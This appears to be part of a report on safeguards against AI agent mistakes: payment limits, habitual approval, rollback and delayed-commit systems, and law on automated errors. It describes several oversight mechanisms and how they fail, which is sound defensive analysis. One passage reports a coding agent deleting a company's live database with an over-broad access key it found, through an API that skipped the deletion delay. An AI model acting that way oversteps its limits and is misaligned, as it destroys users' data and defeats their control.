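The daily limit can also stop correct payments. If the firm pays all its bills on the last day of the month, seventeen genuine invoices for $1,200 each will exceed it. The firm could check last year's payments to see how often this would have happened, and set a higher limit for that day.

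### Short histories and actions without a price

The firm set its first limit just above its largest past payment, so none of its old invoices would have triggered a question. New ones will. If past and future invoices vary in the same way, the chance that the next one is larger than all n earlier ones is

1 ÷ (n + 1).

The chance that a new invoice exceeds the largest past one is 1% with 99 past invoices and 20% with only four. A new user may have no past invoices. A growing business will exceed its old maximum more often than these figures suggest.

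For a newly listed share, an exchange can fall back on the offering price. A new user could likewise start with a supplier's contract or price list, or with what similar customers pay. A simpler solution is to begin with a low limit and accept more questions from the agent for the first month.

Limits are harder to set when harm doesn't grow with the number of files or dollars involved. Deleting 10,000 temporary files may be useful, while deleting one file may destroy the only copy of a contract. A $300 payment to a fraudster is worse than a correct $9,000 tax payment. Someone who limits only these numbers will get many false alarms and miss some of the worst mistakes.

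Part of the answer is to measure something closer to the harm, as brokers do when they compare an order's size with the share's average daily volume. A user could let an agent delete up to 1,000 files that have backups, but none that don't. The agent could pay known suppliers up to $5,000 but would have to ask before sending any money to a new bank account. The system must know which files have backups and which accounts are new, which it can usually look up.

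Numerical limits cannot catch an error in which every number is normal. If an agent emails one confidential document to one wrong person, the number of documents and the number of recipients are both within limits. In markets, such limits also miss a buy order that should have been a sell order. Someone or something has to read the message and compare it with what the user wanted, and a good language model is likely to do this much better than any threshold.

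### Approving by habit

Confirmation requests protect a user only if the user reads them. The Citigroup trader in 2022 dismissed 711 warnings and then clicked through a confirmation of the basket's total value. A customer who is asked to approve every purchase an agent makes will see mostly correct requests, and may soon tap "approve" without reading them.

Robinhood's figures, as reported by Finder, cover accounts and dollars traded, and don't show how often customers approve requests. Even if Robinhood published an approval rate, it could be high whether or not customers read the requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are wrong. A customer who reads them all and rejects only the 10 errors approves 99%. A customer who approves everything without reading has a rate of 100% and lets all 10 errors through.

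A more useful measure is the share of wrong requests that users approve. Companies could estimate it by occasionally sending a fake request with an obvious error, such as a $12,000 payment for a $1,200 invoice, and cancelling the payment if the user approves it. They would need the user's consent, and should run few enough tests that they don't become a nuisance.

The obvious remedy is to ask less often. If the firm in the example pays four bills a day and one in 100 is above $5,000, asking only about those means its employee gets about one question every 25 working days instead of four a day. The wording probably matters as well. An employee can answer "Approve payment?" with a tap, but has to enter a number if the message is "This is ten times the amount on the invoice. Type the amount you want to pay." Fake requests would be an easy way to test whether this works.

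The firm should still assume that someone will eventually approve a bad payment. If an employee approves everything, the $5,000 limit has no effect and only the $50,000 limit remains, which is more than ten times the largest bill the firm has ever paid. Lowering the $50,000 limit to $15,000 would still let the employee approve the correct $9,000 payment, and a careless approval could then cost the firm at most $15,000.

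## Reversing what an AI agent has done

If an employee approves a mistaken $12,000 payment out of habit, the firm can only try to get the money back. A stock exchange can cancel a completed trade because it has prepared for mistakes, but most of what AI agents do happens without such preparation. Software can often restore a file or a database, and it can hold an email until the rest of a task has succeeded, but it can't make other people return what they have received or forget what they have read.

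### What lets a market cancel a trade

Five conditions make cancellation workable:

- A central record shows what traded, when and at what price.
- Settlement comes later, so nobody has to hand back shares or money.
- Members have accepted the rules in advance. Quoine reversed trades without that authority and lost in court.
- The person who decides is not a party to the trade, like the FINRA officer who reviews trades between brokers.
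- The deadline is short, so traders can't wait to see whether a doubtful trade pays off, and other people have less time to act on it.

The table checks five typical agent actions against these conditions.

| Action | Shared record | Delay before it is final | Has the other side agreed in advance? | Neutral decider | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a firm's own database | The firm's logs | None, unless software adds one | There is no other side | Not needed | As long as the backups last |
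| Sending an email | Each side has a copy | Seconds, with some services | No | None | None |
| Paying by card | Yes | Often a day or more | Yes, under the card network's rules | Bank or card network | Weeks or months |
| Sending cryptocurrency on a blockchain | Yes, usually public | Seconds to about an hour | No | Usually none | None |
| Signing a contract | Each side has a copy | Often, until someone performs it | Only if the contract covers errors | Court or arbitrator | Often years |

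Card payments come closest to the market model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) mentions that banks can already void fraudulent transactions. But the card networks wrote their dispute rules mainly for fraud, billing errors and goods that never arrive. If a customer gave an agent the card and told it to shop, a dispute over what it bought may not fit any of these categories.

A blockchain keeps an excellent record of transfers, but usually nobody can reverse them, so Lobstar Wilde's developer had nobody to appeal to when the agent gave away its tokens. Bithumb could take back most of the bitcoin it had credited by mistake because those credits existed only in its own records.

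### Restoring an earlier state

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, published an early design for undoing agents' actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, provided they can undo it. Their program, GoEx, had two ways to undo a change to a database:

- **Reversal.** A language model writes a second command that should cancel the first, and the program tries out the pair on a small imitation of the database. Other users can keep working, but the model may get the undo command wrong.
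- **Versioning.** The program keeps the change provisional until the user accepts it or returns to the earlier version. This is more reliable but slower.

GoEx could also save a copy of an email before deleting it. It could not take back a sent email, so it limited which accounts the agent could use. Patil and colleagues did not measure how often these measures worked.

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, users could not fully recover in 40% of cases, recovered with substantial effort in 29% and recovered easily in 31%. People probably report bad losses more often than trivial ones, so the share of all such mistakes from which users cannot fully recover is likely to be lower.

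The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes apart from the user's real files:

1. The agent works normally, but its changes go into a separate staging area.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot (a record of the files at that moment) and shows the agent what changed.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent cannot accept its own changes.

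In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, they mistook the harmful changes for part of the job, but the user could still discard them. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it, and the user was interrupted 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, which should make users less likely to approve requests out of habit. YoloFS can't undo an agent's having read a password, so it requires the user's permission before the agent opens sensitive files.

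A snapshot can leave out something needed to continue the work. In an experiment in *Returning to Development States* (2026), new agents took over a half-finished repair. They completed it in four of five attempts when given a full snapshot of the machine, but in none of five when given only the saved code changes, because those left out a database the repair needed.

Restoring a snapshot can also undo too much. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had an agent edit a file and then made a second edit on behalf of a colleague. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work every time. Merging the versions preserved that work when the edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

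*EvoUndo* (2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale, in 300 tasks that changed an agent's own software. Restoring a full snapshot never preserved a later, valid change. Restoring only the values that the first change touched worked in all 300 tasks when the later change affected something else, but in only 159 when the two changes overlapped. It therefore seems best to save everything but restore only what the agent changed, after checking whether anyone has changed it since.

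Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for an exact restoration. Someone must have saved the full earlier state, the person restoring it must have the authority to do so alone, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. They classified 536 tools that agents can use and labelled 115 irreversible. The labels are only drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, he agreed with 75 of the 148 labels he rated.

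### Waiting before an action takes effect

Delayed commitment means that software holds an action back until it is safe to make it final. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation:

1. The agent makes the reservations immediately, because Atomix can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee.
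2. Atomix holds the email and tells the agent that it is in a queue.
3. When the agent has finished, Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same bookings is still pending.
4. If every step has succeeded, Atomix sends the email. If the flight booking has failed, it discards the email and cancels the other reservations in reverse order.

The researchers then ran 500 tasks that went wrong, so that the email should not have gone out.

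| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating for completed steps after a failure | 400 |
| Returning to a saved point and trying again | 200 |
| Holding the email | 0 |
| Holding emails, but with this one wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The researchers tested each of five causes of failure 100 times, so the percentages don't predict how often real agents would send a wrong email. Compensation failed for four of the five causes, which accounts for its 400 mistakes.

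Returning to a saved point worked much better when there was no email to hold back. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, where each tool call had a 30% chance of failing, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, returning to a saved point completed 16, and the other methods completed at most two. Waiting therefore helps mainly with actions that nobody can reverse.

But someone has to classify those actions correctly. If a developer mislabels an email as reversible, Atomix sends it immediately. Waghmare and Sufi's trouble with their labels suggests such mistakes will be common.

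Holding an action until a task succeeds also doesn't catch an evident error. An agent that pays $12,000 on a $1,200 invoice may complete every step without a fault, and Atomix would then release the payment. Developers can add their own test before the final step, where it would make sense to compare the payment with the invoice. *Cordon* (2026) builds in a test of this kind, releasing outside effects only after checking them against the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the policy in force.

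Delaying an action is impractical when the next step depends on its result. For example, an agent that needs an answer from a supplier has to send the question first. And if a task ends with two irreversible actions, the second may fail after the first has gone through and can't be undone.

### Offsetting what nobody can undo

A compensating action, such as a refund or a correction, makes up for an earlier action without erasing it. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that use this approach. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step while it plans a task, and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS, which repairs cloud services, keeps a list of its actions and compensates for them in reverse order if it abandons a repair based on a measure of the problem's severity.

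To compensate for an action, an agent has to know whether the action took place. Suppose an agent tries to pay a supplier $1,200 and gets no reply. If it asks for a refund, the supplier may never have received the money, and if it pays again, it may pay twice. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) explains that the agent's own software can't determine whether the payment went through unless the outside service helps, for example by letting the agent look up the payment's status.

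The same paper discusses cases where people have already reacted to an agent's error. If an agent mistakenly tells a customer that a product is sold out, the customer may buy from a competitor, and a correction an hour later doesn't undo that purchase. The firm's only reliable protection is to control when the message goes out.

Few systems can reverse what an agent has done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes rollback as the rarest capability it examined, and undoing outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

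### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud company. Railway's Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that a deletion would help. It found an access key on the user's computer and sent Railway a single command. The key gave access to the customer's whole account, far more than the work required.

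Railway already had a remedy for mistaken deletions. If a customer deleted a database on its website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data. But the agent used an older API, which deleted data immediately. Citigroup's limit based on daily volume had a similar gap in 2022.

The command also made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS's founder reported a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but Tom's Hardware reported that it then restored the data "apparently in full". Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by software and to the backups.

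This was the easiest kind of reversal because the data belonged to PocketOS and nobody else had to give anything back, but restoring the data could not undo the outage.

### Mistakes under the law

The nearest American legal rule is section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that nearly every state has enacted. Suppose a customer wants one printer and types 11 into a shop's automated ordering system. She may cancel the effect of her error if the system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it, in the version printed in Minnesota Legislature's *325L.10 Effect of change or error*. Once she learns of the mistake, the Act also requires that she:

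- promptly tells the shop about it and says that she did not intend to be bound by the order
- takes reasonable steps to return the printers, following the shop's reasonable instructions
- has not used the printers or benefited from them

The shop cannot remove this right in its terms of sale, but the right does not apply if the shop shows the customer her order and lets her change it, even if she clicks "Confirm" without reading. The Act thus relies on a soft warning, and her right under section 10 does not depend on whether the shop should have noticed that 11 printers was a strange order.

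The right belongs to an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's automated system. It probably would not apply if the customer had asked for one printer and her own agent had ordered 11. She would then have to rely on the contract or the ordinary law of mistake.

Another part of section 10 is more useful to firms whose agents trade with each other. Suppose a buyer and a seller agree that the seller's system will repeat every quantity back to the buyer before accepting an order. The buyer's agent mistakenly orders 5,000 boxes, and the seller's system doesn't repeat the quantity. If the buyer followed the agreed procedure and repeating the quantity would have revealed the error, the buyer may cancel the order.

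The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a newer template for national laws from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), deals directly with mistakes by automated systems. It covers systems that operate non-deterministically, as language models usually do. Under article 8, the other party may not rely on an automated system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

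If an agent offers $90,000 for a $900 laptop, the seller should know that something is wrong, but an offer of $990 might be genuine. The SEC defended cancelling stock trades on similar grounds. But a court may need months to decide what a seller should have known, while an exchange officer can compare a price with a percentage threshold in minutes.

Businesses could agree on their own threshold. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting standard terms for firms that make contracts through automated systems, and those terms might be a convenient place for the threshold.

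### An illustrative cancellation rule

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers. It is for an online marketplace where businesses' agents place orders with one another, and all businesses accept the rule when they join.

| Part of the rule | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The order's value, the buyer's last ten orders from the same seller, and the time of the order |
| Threshold | The order is worth at least ten times the median of those ten orders |
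| Deadline | The buyer asks within 30 minutes, and the marketplace holds the payment until then |
| Decider | A marketplace employee with no stake in the order |
| Remedy | The marketplace cancels the order, and the buyer pays any loss the seller can prove it suffered by relying on it |

Suppose a café usually buys 40 bags of coffee at $10 each from a roaster, so its median order is $400. The café's AI agent orders 400 bags for $4,000, exactly ten times the median. The owner asks to cancel the order 20 minutes later.

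By then the roaster has spent $2,400 on raw beans. The importer has not joined the marketplace and won't take them back, and the roaster can resell them for only $1,900. If the marketplace simply cancelled the café's order, the roaster would lose $500 through no fault of its own. Under the rule, the café pays that $500.

The roaster still loses the profit it expected from the sale, but it had no good claim to profit from an obvious mistake. The café has to decide whether cancellation is worth the cost. If the roaster had already roasted the beans to the café's recipe and stood to lose $3,500, the café might do better to keep the coffee. The marketplace should therefore tell the buyer the seller's loss before finalizing the cancellation. It should also ask for invoices, because the seller has a reason to exaggerate.

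*Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that users may watch their agents less carefully if they can reverse mistakes, much as critics of cancelling trades worry that it rewards careless sellers. Making the buyer cover the supplier's loss reduces this problem, but a careless buyer still pays nothing if the supplier has not yet acted on the order.

A 30-minute deadline may protect sellers less than it protects traders, because the roaster's agent could order the beans within seconds. The marketplace could mark any order above the threshold as provisional, so that the seller's agent waits. But if the marketplace can calculate the threshold that quickly, it should first ask the café to confirm the order. It would then need the cancellation rule only for mistaken orders that someone had confirmed without reading.

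The same remedy would have protected the trader in the flash-crash example, who lost $18,000 when the exchange cancelled her purchase but not her resale. The cancellation left the person who sold to her $23,000 better off, so that person could have covered her whole loss and kept $5,000. An exchange could hardly calculate thousands of such losses in one evening, but a marketplace that cancels a few orders a month could.
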